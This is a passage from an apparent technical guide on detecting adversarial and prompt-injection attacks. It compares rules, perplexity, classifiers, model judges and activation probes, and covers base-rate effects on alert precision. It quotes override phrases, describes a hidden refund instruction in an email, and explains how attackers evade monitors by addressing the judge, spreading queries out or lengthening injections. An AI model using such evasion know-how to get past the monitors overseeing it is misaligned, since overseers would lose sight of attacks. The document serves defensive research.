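Another approach runs two different models on the same image. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) did this for cars, using one model that draws boxes around objects and another that traces their outlines. A pair of detections matches if both models give the object the same label and place it in roughly the same position. If the models find *n*₁ and *n*₂ objects and *m* of them match, the consistency score works out as

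*C* = 2*m* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

If the first model reports 10 objects, the second reports 8, and 6 match, the agreement score *C* is 0.67. If an attack makes the first model report 30 objects while the second reports 9, and only 3 match, *C* falls to 0.15. The detector flags images with low scores. For one tested model, a threshold of 0.75 would have caused false alarms, and a threshold of 0.2 would have missed attacks. Benign scenes in which the models often disagree, such as a crowded street at night, are likely to be hard to distinguish from attacks.

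Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street scenes. The AUC was above 85% for every pair and above 95% for most. Surprisingly, pairs with similar designs were often the least consistent under attack. An attack on one model usually fools a similar model too, but here it fooled them in different ways. In one pair, the targeted model reported many more motorcycles and riders than the other. The check uses only the models' outputs, and it adds little computation in a car that already runs both models. In the main tests, each attack targeted only one model. An attacker who targeted both at once might get them to give the same wrong answer.

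### Can the bank use these methods?

*FraudBench* (2026) points out that each feature in fraud data has an operational meaning, so methods for testing robustness don't carry over directly from other fields. JPEG compression, for example, can't be applied to a card payment. Small edits also have different effects, because a picture stays the same when one pixel changes, but switching the merchant type from groceries to gambling creates a different payment.

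The bank could instead vary only the amount by a few per cent and the time by a few minutes, and flag payments whose fraud score jumps. This might catch a fraudster who has found an amount just below the point where the model would flag the payment. But FraudBench also notes that fraud detection relies heavily on *gradient-boosted decision trees*, which add up the results of many small yes-or-no rules. Scores from such a model jump whenever a feature crosses the boundary of a rule, and an honest customer's payment of £99.99 may also be next to a boundary. Trees also have no layers of activations, so Yun and colleagues' method doesn't apply to them.

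*Foe for Fraud* (2025) found that people can attack card-fraud detection models without seeing inside them, including with attacks prepared on a different model. To detect such attacks, comparing two models may suit the bank better than making small changes to the payment. The bank could train one model on the fields that the payer controls and another on the account's history, then look more closely at payments on which they disagree. Chen and colleagues tested only images, so the bank would have to test whether this works on payments.

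### Rules and perplexity for text

*Fixed rules* search a text for words, phrases or formatting that attackers often use. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) look for phrases that override earlier instructions, text made to look like the system's own prompt, attempts to give the model a new role, and tricks for evading filters. A rule-based detector can add points for each sign and flag the text if the total is too high. It needs only the text, runs in a tiny fraction of a second and gives staff a reason for each alarm.

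Attackers can get around rules by rewording the text. The e-mail about the coffee machine only claims that the refund policy has changed, so a rule that matches phrases like "ignore your instructions" would miss it. A rule against white text on a white background would catch it, but would also flag newsletters that hide preview text the same way. Word lists can also flag harmless messages, such as "please ignore my last e-mail" and "my heating system is broken".

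*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁))

If a language model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, and random characters have high perplexity. Measuring perplexity can help detect jailbreaks that a program has found by trial and error, because they often end in a string of nonsense.

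Averaging perplexity over a whole message can hide a short attack in a long one. Suppose normal tokens have a probability of 1 in 20 and an attacker adds ten tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the ten tokens follow 50 normal ones, the perplexity of the whole message is 56, but if they follow 500, it is only 23. The detector should therefore also calculate perplexity over short stretches of text, where the ten strange tokens would score 10,000.

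The shop can compute perplexity with any language model that exposes its token probabilities, so it can run a small one separately from the chatbot's model. Each check takes one pass of the small model over the text. False alarms usually come from order numbers, error messages and languages that the small model handles poorly. Perplexity doesn't help detect the coffee-machine e-mail, because the hidden instruction is in fluent English. Most attackers who write their own injections will produce fluent text, so for this shop perplexity is at best an extra signal.

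### Trained classifiers and model judges

A *trained classifier* learns from examples that people have labelled as attacks or harmless. The simplest kind counts words and gives each a weight, so "refund" might add a little to the score and "disregard" a lot. A small *transformer*, the type of network behind modern language models, also takes word order and context into account. Both kinds need only the text when they run, and even the small transformer needs much less computation than a full language model. Most of the effort goes into collecting good examples of attacks and harmless messages, because the classifier can learn only from those its developers provide.

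Akinrele and Gowda compared word-based, rule-based and transformer detectors, and combinations of them. Transformers did best overall, but the simple word-based classifier stayed competitive on a test with many benign inputs that were hard to classify. Adding rule-based signals to a transformer helped slightly in some settings. No detector did best on every test, which suggests that a company should try a cheap classifier on its own messages before paying for a larger one. Classifiers can also make the same mistakes as word lists. Akinrele and Gowda cite earlier research in which harmless prompts set off detectors just because they contained "ignore" or "system".

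A *model judge* is a second language model instructed to decide whether a text is an attack. The monitor sends it the text with a question and gets a score, either by asking for a number or by using the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". The judge can be a hosted model, so the operator doesn't need access to any model's internals.

A judge's advantage is that it can take context into account. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection in a tool's output as text that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. By this definition, a note asking staff to bring a laptop to a meeting is harmless, although it is an instruction. A detector that sees only the note can't apply the definition, but a judge can also be given the user's request. For the shop's e-mails, the judge would also need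 the real refund policy, because a customer who asks for a refund is doing nothing wrong. Without the policy, the judge could easily flag an honest customer who quotes last year's version.

Judges are slow and can be fooled. Kale and Vishwanath, citing other researchers, report that a judge takes around one second per item, so operators tend to keep judges for inputs that a faster check has already flagged. The judge also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can address the judge as well as the chatbot ("this message has already passed the security review"). Anthropic's coding assistant avoids this by keeping tool results away from the classifier that judges its actions. The shop could do the same by having a judge compare the proposed refund with the order record, without showing the judge the e-mail.

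### Probes on the model's activations

A linear probe, like the one in Anthropic's jailbreak defence, turns the protected model's activations into a score. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* the list of learned weights and *b* a constant, the score is

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*))

With three activations of 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5, weights of 1.5, −1.0 and 2.0, and *b* = −2, the sum in the exponent is 1.4 and the score is 0.80. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations.

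Kale and Vishwanath trained probes to detect indirect prompt injection in six open-weight models. They ran each model about 23,000 times on simulated banking, office work, chat and travel booking tasks, with and without instructions planted in the data it read. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of its input before each reply or tool call. For each layer, they trained a probe to distinguish activations recorded after a planted instruction from the rest. They then chose the layer whose probe did best on a held-back fifth of the training data.

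Other detectors use the model's internals differently. One, described by Kale and Vishwanath, compares the activations before and after the model reads outside text to see whether the text has changed the model's task. Another tracks how the model's attention shifts from the original instruction to an injected one.

A probe takes little compute and measures how the protected model itself processes the text. It can mistake harmless text formatted like an injection for an attack, unless its training data included such text. An attacker who knows about the probe may be able to write text that produces harmless-looking activations, but Kale and Vishwanath did not test this.

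For operators who rent their model, the larger obstacle is getting access to its internals. Kale and Vishwanath therefore recommend probes for open models that a team hosts itself. They also report that Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs across many of its products. An operator who rents a model from a provider that runs probes might benefit from them without seeing their scores.

### Series of queries

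All the methods so far score one input at a time, so they are unlikely to catch the criminal who sends the bank hundreds of small payments to learn which ones it declines. OWASP suggests looking for many inputs that differ only slightly, especially if the model's confidence gradually rises, and for inputs that cover the whole range of possibilities too evenly. The monitor should compare each input with a longer stretch of past traffic, not just the previous one, because an attacker can put unrelated inputs in between.

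Ko, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed PrivMon, for example, to detect two kinds of attack on the training data of image models. In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data, which could reveal, for instance, that a person has a certain disease. In *model inversion*, the attacker tries to reconstruct something from that data, such as a face. Both can work even when the model returns only a label.

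Many similar queries can signal an attack, because some attacks need them. To test whether a picture was in the training data, one form of membership inference keeps altering it until the model's label changes. Pictures from the training data usually need a larger change. This test takes 4,000 to 5,000 queries per picture, and reconstructing a face takes more than 50,000.

PrivMon handles each new query in these steps:

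1. Run a small, publicly available image network on the query to get a list of features. Rotating or shifting a picture changes its pixels a lot but these features much less.
2. Convert the features into a code of ones and zeros. Each digit records on which side of a random dividing plane the features fall, so similar pictures get similar codes.
3. Use the codes to find the two most similar queries among the last 5,000.
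4. Average the two distances, and flag the query if the average is below a threshold.
5. Add the query to the stored ones and delete the oldest.

The codes save time because PrivMon makes exact comparisons only with queries whose codes match. It processed over 2.2 million tiny images a day on one server, or about 540,000 slightly larger ones. It doesn't need access to the protected model, so an outside firm with a copy of the queries could run it.

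Ko and colleagues tested PrivMon against four attacks. Its AUC was almost 100% for those that alter a picture until the label changes. For membership inference with rotated or shifted pictures, the AUC was between 88% and 95%, while an earlier system that compares pixels reached only 50% to 56%. For attacks that reconstruct faces, it was 70% on one set of faces and 93% on another. PrivMon accepted at most two malicious queries before it first detected an attack. When it also left flagged queries unanswered, the share of faces the attacker could reconstruct fell from 65% to 10% on one set and from 89% to 12% on the other. False-positive rates were below 5%.

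A check on single inputs could not have produced these results, because a slightly rotated photo is normal on its own. It becomes suspicious only when it arrives just after several similar ones.

An attacker can respond by spreading the queries out. If the system receives *Q* queries a day and the attacker needs to send *M* queries within *T* days, the attacker can space them at most about *QT*/*M* queries apart. Ko and colleagues give the example of a system that receives a million queries a day and an attack that needs 50,000 in 30 days. The malicious queries are then at most 600 apart, so some window of 5,000 queries contains at least nine of them. To have only one in each window, the attacker would have to spread the attack over 250 days.

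That calculation assumes a single target. Ko and colleagues also simulated an attacker who worked on 2,500 pictures in parallel, so that similar queries rarely fell into the same window. PrivMon then missed 90–98% of the malicious queries. With a window of 100,000 it missed 9–30%, but the false-positive rate rose to 5–10%. An attacker who used PrivMon's own feature network to craft dissimilar queries escaped detection completely, though this usually made the attacks less effective.

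PrivMon's window covers queries from all users. The bank would do better to also keep a separate window for each account, card and device, so that other customers' traffic can't push out an attacker's earlier payments. An attacker with many stolen cards would still evade the single-card windows, which is a reason to group payments by merchant and device too.

Payments also need a different measure of similarity. *Gower distance*, another of OWASP's suggestions for records, averages the differences between fields. The difference between two numbers is the gap divided by the possible range, and the difference between two categories is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For example, if amounts range up to £500, the distance between a £4 payment at 14:00 and a £9 payment at 15:00 with the same device and merchant type is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.013. An £80 payment at 09:00 from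 the same device to a different type of merchant would be 0.34 away from the first.

Someone who buys the same coffee every morning also produces very small distances, as does a customer who retries a declined payment. The bank should therefore look for similarity combined with a sign of searching, such as amounts that rise gradually until the bank declines one. The shop could similarly compare the meaning of recent chat messages to find a person who keeps rewording an injection. This would raise some false alarms, for example when a hundred customers complain about the same late delivery.

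Monitoring a series of inputs can't catch an attack that works the first time. OWASP notes that an attacker can prepare an evasion attack on a similar model without querying the real one, and that many prompt injections use standard texts that need no trial and error.

### Which methods suit the bank and the shop

The table shows which methods each organisation could use. The last column matters most to customers of a hosted model and to outside monitoring firms, because neither can usually see the model's internals. The bank could run an internal detector itself and send only the scores to an outside firm. The shop could train a probe on a small open model that receives the same messages as the chatbot, but the probe would measure how the small model processes the text, which may differ from how the chatbot's model does.

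| Method | Bank's fraud model | Shop's chatbot | Needs the protected model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Useful for odd payments, weak against disguised ones | Limited use, for unusual messages or attachments | No |
| Distance between hidden features | Only if the model is a neural network | Not available | Yes |
| Consistency under transformation | Possible with small changes to amount and time, but needs testing | Useful for photos of damaged goods, if the image model returns probabilities | No |
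| Comparison of layers | Only if the model is a neural network | Not available | Yes |
| Agreement between two models | Possible, but needs testing | Possible for photos | No |
| Fixed rules | Useful for known fraud patterns | Useful for hidden text and familiar phrases | No |
| Perplexity | Not suitable | Useful for nonsense strings only | No |
| Classifier trained on attacks | Useful if the bank has labelled examples | A good general first check | No |
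| Model judge | Too slow before approval | Useful for suspicious messages and large refunds | No |
| Activation probe | Only if the model is a neural network | Only the supplier can run one | Yes |
| Comparison with recent queries | Useful against testing of stolen cards and copying of the model | Useful against repeated attempts | No |

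## Why are most alarms false when attacks are rare?

If attacks are rare enough, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Harmless inputs then outnumber attacks so heavily that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more alarms than the attacks do. An operator can calculate what share of alarms will be false from the base rate of attacks and the detector's recall and false-positive rate.

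### Calculating precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* inputs, *bN* are attacks, and the detector flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* inputs are harmless, and the detector flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Dividing true alerts by false alerts gives the same result as odds:

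odds of an attack after an alert = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *f*

The first fraction is the odds of an attack before the alert, and an alert multiplies those odds by *r*/*f*. The chatbot's detector in the earlier table of 1,000 inputs had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so *r*/*f* is 18. One input in ten was an attack, so an alert raised the odds from 1:9 to 2:1, giving a precision of 67%. If only one input in a thousand were an attack, the same alert would raise the odds from 1:999 to about 1:56, and precision would be under 2%.

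### A million inputs a day

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 0.1% are attacks. Its recall is 95% and its false-positive rate is 1.27%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless inputs | about 12,700 | about 986,300 | 999,000 |
| Total | about 13,600 | about 986,400 | 1,000,000 |

At 7% precision, about 13 of every 14 alerts are false. Such low precision is realistic for prompt injection detection. Shire and Kim (2026) calculated in *PIDS-Bench* that one detector's precision would fall from 0.893 to 0.070 as the share of attacks fell from 10% to 0.1%.

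If an employee needs three minutes per alert (an assumption), triaging 13,600 alerts a day takes about 680 hours, or 85 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security work, puts the median organisation at about 100 security alerts a day and the largest ones at close to 1,000, but notes that no standard benchmark exists and that some reports give figures well over 10,000. Few teams at any of these volumes could handle another 13,600.

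Catching more attacks would hardly help. With a perfect recall of 100%, precision would rise only from 7.0% to 7.3%. To get half of the alerts right, the operator needs as many true alerts as false ones, so *br* = (1 − *b*)*f*, and

*f* = *br* / (1 − *b*) = 0.001 × 0.95 / 0.999 ≈ 0.095%

That is one false alarm per 1,050 harmless inputs, about a thirteenth of the original rate. Triage would then take 95 hours a day, which is still twelve people's work. A precision of 90% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.011%. As a rule of thumb, when attacks are rare, at least half of the alerts will be real only if the false-positive rate is no higher than the base rate of attacks.

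Apart from raising the threshold, the operator can send flagged inputs to a second check, as in the two-stage designs described earlier. If that check confirms 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms, it multiplies the odds that a flagged input is an attack by another 18, and precision rises from 7% to 57%. The gain is smaller if the two checks make the same mistakes. For example, both may well flag a hard benign input, such as a customer's question about phishing e-mails.

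The unflagged inputs look very safe by comparison, since only about one in 20,000 is an attack. Most of that safety comes from the low base rate, because only one in 1,000 inputs was an attack before monitoring. An operator could truthfully advertise that "99.995% of released messages are harmless", but the figure would be 99.9% without a monitor.

### Axelsson's argument

The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

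He then applied the same reasoning to a small computer network with a few dozen users. Each day it produces 1,000,000 log records and has two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate, lowering recall to a more realistic 70% only reduces precision from 67% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system.

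The number of alarms can be manageable even when precision is very low. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, alongside at most two real ones. One person could perhaps check that many, but Axelsson expected that people would stop caring about alarms that were so rarely real.

He says his numbers are assumptions about an imaginary network, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them. He also saw no reason for the problem to fade, since faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that researchers still lacked a clear understanding of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

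### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Part of the reason is that researchers often report the *AUROC*, a measure that ignores the base rate. It is the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which plots a detector's recall against its false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC, called the AUC in the previous section, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input.

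The number of harmless inputs doesn't in itself affect a detector's AUROC, which is the share of attack-harmless pairs in which the attack scores higher. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless inputs score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags both attacks and one harmless input, so its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, is 67%.

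If we copy each harmless input a thousand times, the attack scores higher in 5,000 of 6,000 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the detector now flags two attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, so its precision is 0.2%. The AUROC stays the same because the ROC curve plots only recall and the false-positive rate. Recall is a share of the attacks alone, and the false-positive rate is a share of the harmless inputs alone, so neither depends on how many harmless inputs there are for each attack.

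The AUROC also includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. In the million-input example, an operator who wants half of the alerts to be real needs a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which is the leftmost thousandth of the curve. A detector can perform badly in that range and still have an excellent AUROC.

### A test on hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures how much this matters for programs that act by calling tools, like the shop's chatbot. In the paper's scenario, the attacks are indirect prompt injections in tool outputs. A detector scores the record of tool calls after each session ends, so it can't prevent a hijacking, and an analyst reviews any session it flags.

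In eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied its own share.

Their main test used AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial sessions that a language model generated for e-mail, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. It contains 4,000 ordinary sessions, 1,500 benign ones that are hard to classify, 1,500 failed attacks and 5,536 hijacked sessions. They trained several detectors on about 70% of the data and set each threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. They then measured recall and false-positive rate on 831 hijacked and 825 harmless sessions that were not in the training data, and used the precision formula to calculate what share of alarms would be correct if only 2% of sessions were hijacked.

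AlignmentCheck, the exception in the table below, is an existing monitor that needs no training. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and prompts it to judge whether each action serves a goal that the user didn't set.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten measures of behaviour, such as session length | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
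| The same plus counts of each tool used | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| The same ten measures plus the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Words in the full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% of 825 | at least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The second detector, which has a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879, shows the problem best. Its precision is 80% on the test sessions, about half of which were hijacked. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%, so an analyst would open about 250 flagged sessions to find one that was hijacked.

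Abbasi and colleagues traced the apparent success of the detector that reads the full text to the way AgentDrift was made. The generator used a different template for each kind of session. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary training sessions and under 5% of hijacked ones. Real attacks are unlikely to differ from ordinary sessions in such an easily detected way.

Even without that flaw, 825 harmless sessions are too few to prove a very low false-positive rate. A detector that flags none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.4%. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would then be around 15%. As a rough guide, a tester who sees no false alarms in *n* harmless inputs can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a monitor meets the 0.095% target from the million-input example would therefore take about 3,200 harmless inputs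 without a false alarm.

The mix of harmless sessions also makes a large difference. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of hard benign ones. If a share *h* of the harmless sessions are hard, its overall false-positive rate is

*f* = (1 − *h*) × 11.8% + *h* × 38.7%

| Harmless sessions in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
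| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| The test's own mix, with 27% hard | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Precision changes threefold even though the detector, the threshold and the base rate stay the same. A software company's support desk probably gets many more messages full of commands and security terms than a shop that sells coffee machines, so it should expect lower precision from the same product.

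Abbasi and colleagues also tried the same detector on recorded runs from AgentDojo, another test environment, and it flagged 22.5% of hijacked sessions and 22.4% of harmless ones. In the odds formula, *r*/*f* is then almost exactly 1, so an alert barely changed the odds that a session had been hijacked. In another test, they added 1,200 characters to the text that the attacker had planted in AgentDrift sessions, and recall fell from 77% to 3%. If the false-positive rate stays at 19%, a flagged session is less likely to be hijacked than an average one. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent.

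AlignmentCheck handled the change of data better. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and only 3.8% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 32% of its alarms would be real, though the uncertainty is wide (20% to 59%) because there were only 392 harmless sessions. On AgentDrift, the same monitor's precision was only 5.4%, so operators can't use either figure to predict precision on their own traffic.

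The study is strong evidence that a detector with a high AUROC can still produce a useless stream of alerts. It is weaker evidence of how precise these detectors would be in practice, because most of the sessions are artificial and the 2% figure is an assumption.

### How rare are attacks on AI systems?

Few people have measured the base rate in real AI traffic. The two largest measurements cover CVs and public web pages.

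Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that people can't see but software can read. Their detector flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of these flags are false, so they slightly overstate the result when they call it a "conservative lower bound". The true figure is probably still close to 1%.

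Over 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instructions, only hidden data such as extra skills. If only text that gives the model instructions counts as prompt injection, the base rate falls to about 0.07%, or 140 CVs, based on the shares that Zhang and colleagues report. The base rate depends on what the operator counts as an attack, and a detector built for one definition can do badly under another. Zhang and colleagues ran three general prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 CVs, 1% of which contained hidden text. One detector caught 87% of the CVs with hidden text, but its precision was only 0.9% because it flagged nearly every CV. The other two had precisions of 58% and 46% but caught only 7% and 5% of the CVs with hidden text.

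The figure is far lower for web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. The true number is likely higher, because the search missed any injection that used other words.

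Their phrase search also shows that a crude method can have tolerable precision even when attacks are very rare. It matched 20,350 pages, and about 48% of them contained a real injection. Precision was this high because only about 9 in a million harmless pages matched. The drawback is that the search's recall, the share of real injections it found, is unknown.

Neither measurement gives the base rate for the bank or the shop. Job applicants have a reason to cheat, whereas most people who publish web pages have nothing to gain from misleading a chatbot. An attacker who targets the shop will choose pages that its chatbot reads, so the average over the whole web could be far too low for the shop. The bank can count disputed transactions, but that count doesn't show how many fraudsters deliberately shaped a payment to fool the model.

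It is therefore safer to calculate precision over a range. The table assumes a recall of 95% throughout.

| Base rate | False-positive rate 1.27% | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per million (public web pages) | 0.06% | 0.8% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.1% (close to CVs with hidden instructions) | 7% | 49% | 90% |
| 1% (CVs with any hidden text) | 43% | 91% | 99% |
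| 10% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |

The shop could estimate its own base rate by labelling a random sample of messages, but the sample has to be large. If 0.1% of messages are attacks, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten attacks, which is enough to tell 0.1% from 1% but not from 0.15%. The base rate can also jump overnight if someone publishes a working injection, which increases both the number of alerts and their precision.

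### What false alarms do to the people who check them

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in how well analysts handle alerts when too many arrive or too many are false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on the problem and defines it by three measures: the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, and the drop in analysts' accuracy during a shift. Fatigue sets in when at least one of these exceeds what a particular team can tolerate.

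Analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole classes of alerts, skimming for alerts marked severe, and trusting the tool's severity score. These methods save time but leave gaps for a careful attacker. If the shop's staff get tired of alerts about newsletters with hidden preview text, they might suppress every alert about white text, and the £180 refund e-mail would get through. *The Exclusion Ratchet (2026)*, a study of detection rules, points out that such a change is permanent, whereas a decision on a single alert affects only that alert.

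Ndichu and colleagues also cite a measurement from one large security operations centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* adds that the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, so 0.01% is roughly 2 to 13 alerts. It also reports that another 27% came from attack attempts that didn't compromise anything, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. Calling 99.99% of the alerts false would therefore understate the detectors' accuracy, because more than a quarter concerned real attackers. The distinction matters less for the analysts, who still had to look at tens of thousands of alerts to find a handful that needed urgent action.

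The arithmetic showing that most alarms are false is stronger than the evidence that false alarms harm analysts' judgement. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff can tolerate, so he drew on research about power stations, paper mills and ships. He judged from it that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half of its alarms were false. For accuracy in modern security centres, Ndichu and colleagues rely mainly on interviews with analysts and on practitioners' reports. They also found that only a small share of studies tested methods in working centres. This evidence is enough to conclude that staff ignore alerts when most are false, but not to give the precision at which they start.

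Low precision does less harm when nobody has to read the alerts. For example, if a bank responds to a flag only by asking the cardholder to confirm the payment, acting on flags may be worthwhile even when most of them are false.

Precision can also be high when a detector works on cases that are already suspicious. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigates security incidents and raises alerts about activity that other tools missed. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts, and 80.1% were correct. These are Microsoft's own figures, and the graded alerts may not be typical. Still, the result fits the formula, because attacks are probably far more common among incidents under investigation than in raw traffic. The shop could get some of this benefit by having staff review only the flagged messages that also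 led the chatbot to propose a refund.

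## Do a detector's test results hold on new traffic and new attacks?

An operator needs a detector's recall and false-positive rate to calculate its precision, and usually has to take both from someone else's tests. Both can change a lot when the traffic or attacks differ from those in the tests. Most of the recent evidence concerns prompt injection, so it applies more directly to the shop than to the bank.

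### False alarms on harmless talk about security

Researchers often sum up a detector with its *F1 score*, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The chatbot's detector in the table of 1,000 inputs had 67% precision and 90% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.77. Precision falls when attacks become rarer, and F1 falls with it, so an F1 measured on a test set that is half attacks doesn't apply to live traffic.

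Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to find other problems that a high F1 score can miss. They tested seven detectors: three they had trained themselves (a word-counting model and two small transformers, DistilBERT and DeBERTa), two ready-made prompt-injection classifiers, and two general safety classifiers. They froze the test sets and published checksums so that anyone can tell whether a file has changed. They also fixed every detector's threshold before the harder tests, so they couldn't adjust it afterwards to improve the results.

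On the main test of 3,918 prompts, 53% of them attacks, DeBERTa did best, with an F1 of 0.988, and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Shire and Kim then tested it on 872 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour, chosen from three public collections of conversations and instructions. DeBERTa flagged 31.4% of these, and the other two detectors they had trained flagged about 46%. Mislabelled attacks can't explain this, because a second person who labelled a sample of 200 hard benign prompts without seeing the original labels disagreed about only one.

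Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the three detectors they had trained, repeating the training five times. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the 872 prompts. With F1 held at 0.95 or more, the lowest average false-positive rates were between 23% and 28%.

This is because the wrongly flagged prompts tend to score well above the threshold. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the hard benign prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1, with few in between. The word-counting detector's weights are readable and suggest why. It gives high weights to "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system", so a request for help writing a system prompt that *resists* hijacking scored 0.85. The transformers may rely on similar cues, but Shire and Kim didn't test that.

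One ready-made classifier, from ProtectAI, flagged only 8.3% of the 872 prompts. But its F1 was 0.90, and tuning its threshold raised that only to 0.93. It also flagged 41% of another 600 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim wrote to resemble attacks. The general safety classifiers raised fewer false alarms than most of the others but missed more than half of the attacks.

None of these percentages estimates the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, because Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult. To estimate that rate, an operator has to know how common such prompts are in its own traffic. If 2% of the shop's harmless messages were like the 872 difficult prompts and the rest were like those in the main test, DeBERTa would flag about 1.8% of all the shop's harmless messages. At a software company where 30% of harmless messages were like the difficult prompts, it would flag about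 10%.

To reduce false positives, Shire and Kim added 419 hard benign inputs to the training data and retrained both transformers. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the 600 written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the 872 collected ones. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no clear difference. The added examples resembled the written prompts, so the detector seems to have learned to recognise that style. Examples collected from real conversations might work better, but nobody has tried them on this benchmark.

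Changing the subject matter caused further trouble. For this test, Shire and Kim combined harmless texts from four specialist fields with attacks phrased in each field's vocabulary. DistilBERT, which had an F1 of 0.983 on the main test, did as follows:

| Field | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% |
| Law | 25% | 99% |
| Computer code | 2.9% | 44% |

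The figure for law is rough because it varied widely between training runs. Still, a law firm and a software company that bought this detector would have opposite complaints, and an average over the four fields would hide both.

### Attacks that score almost zero

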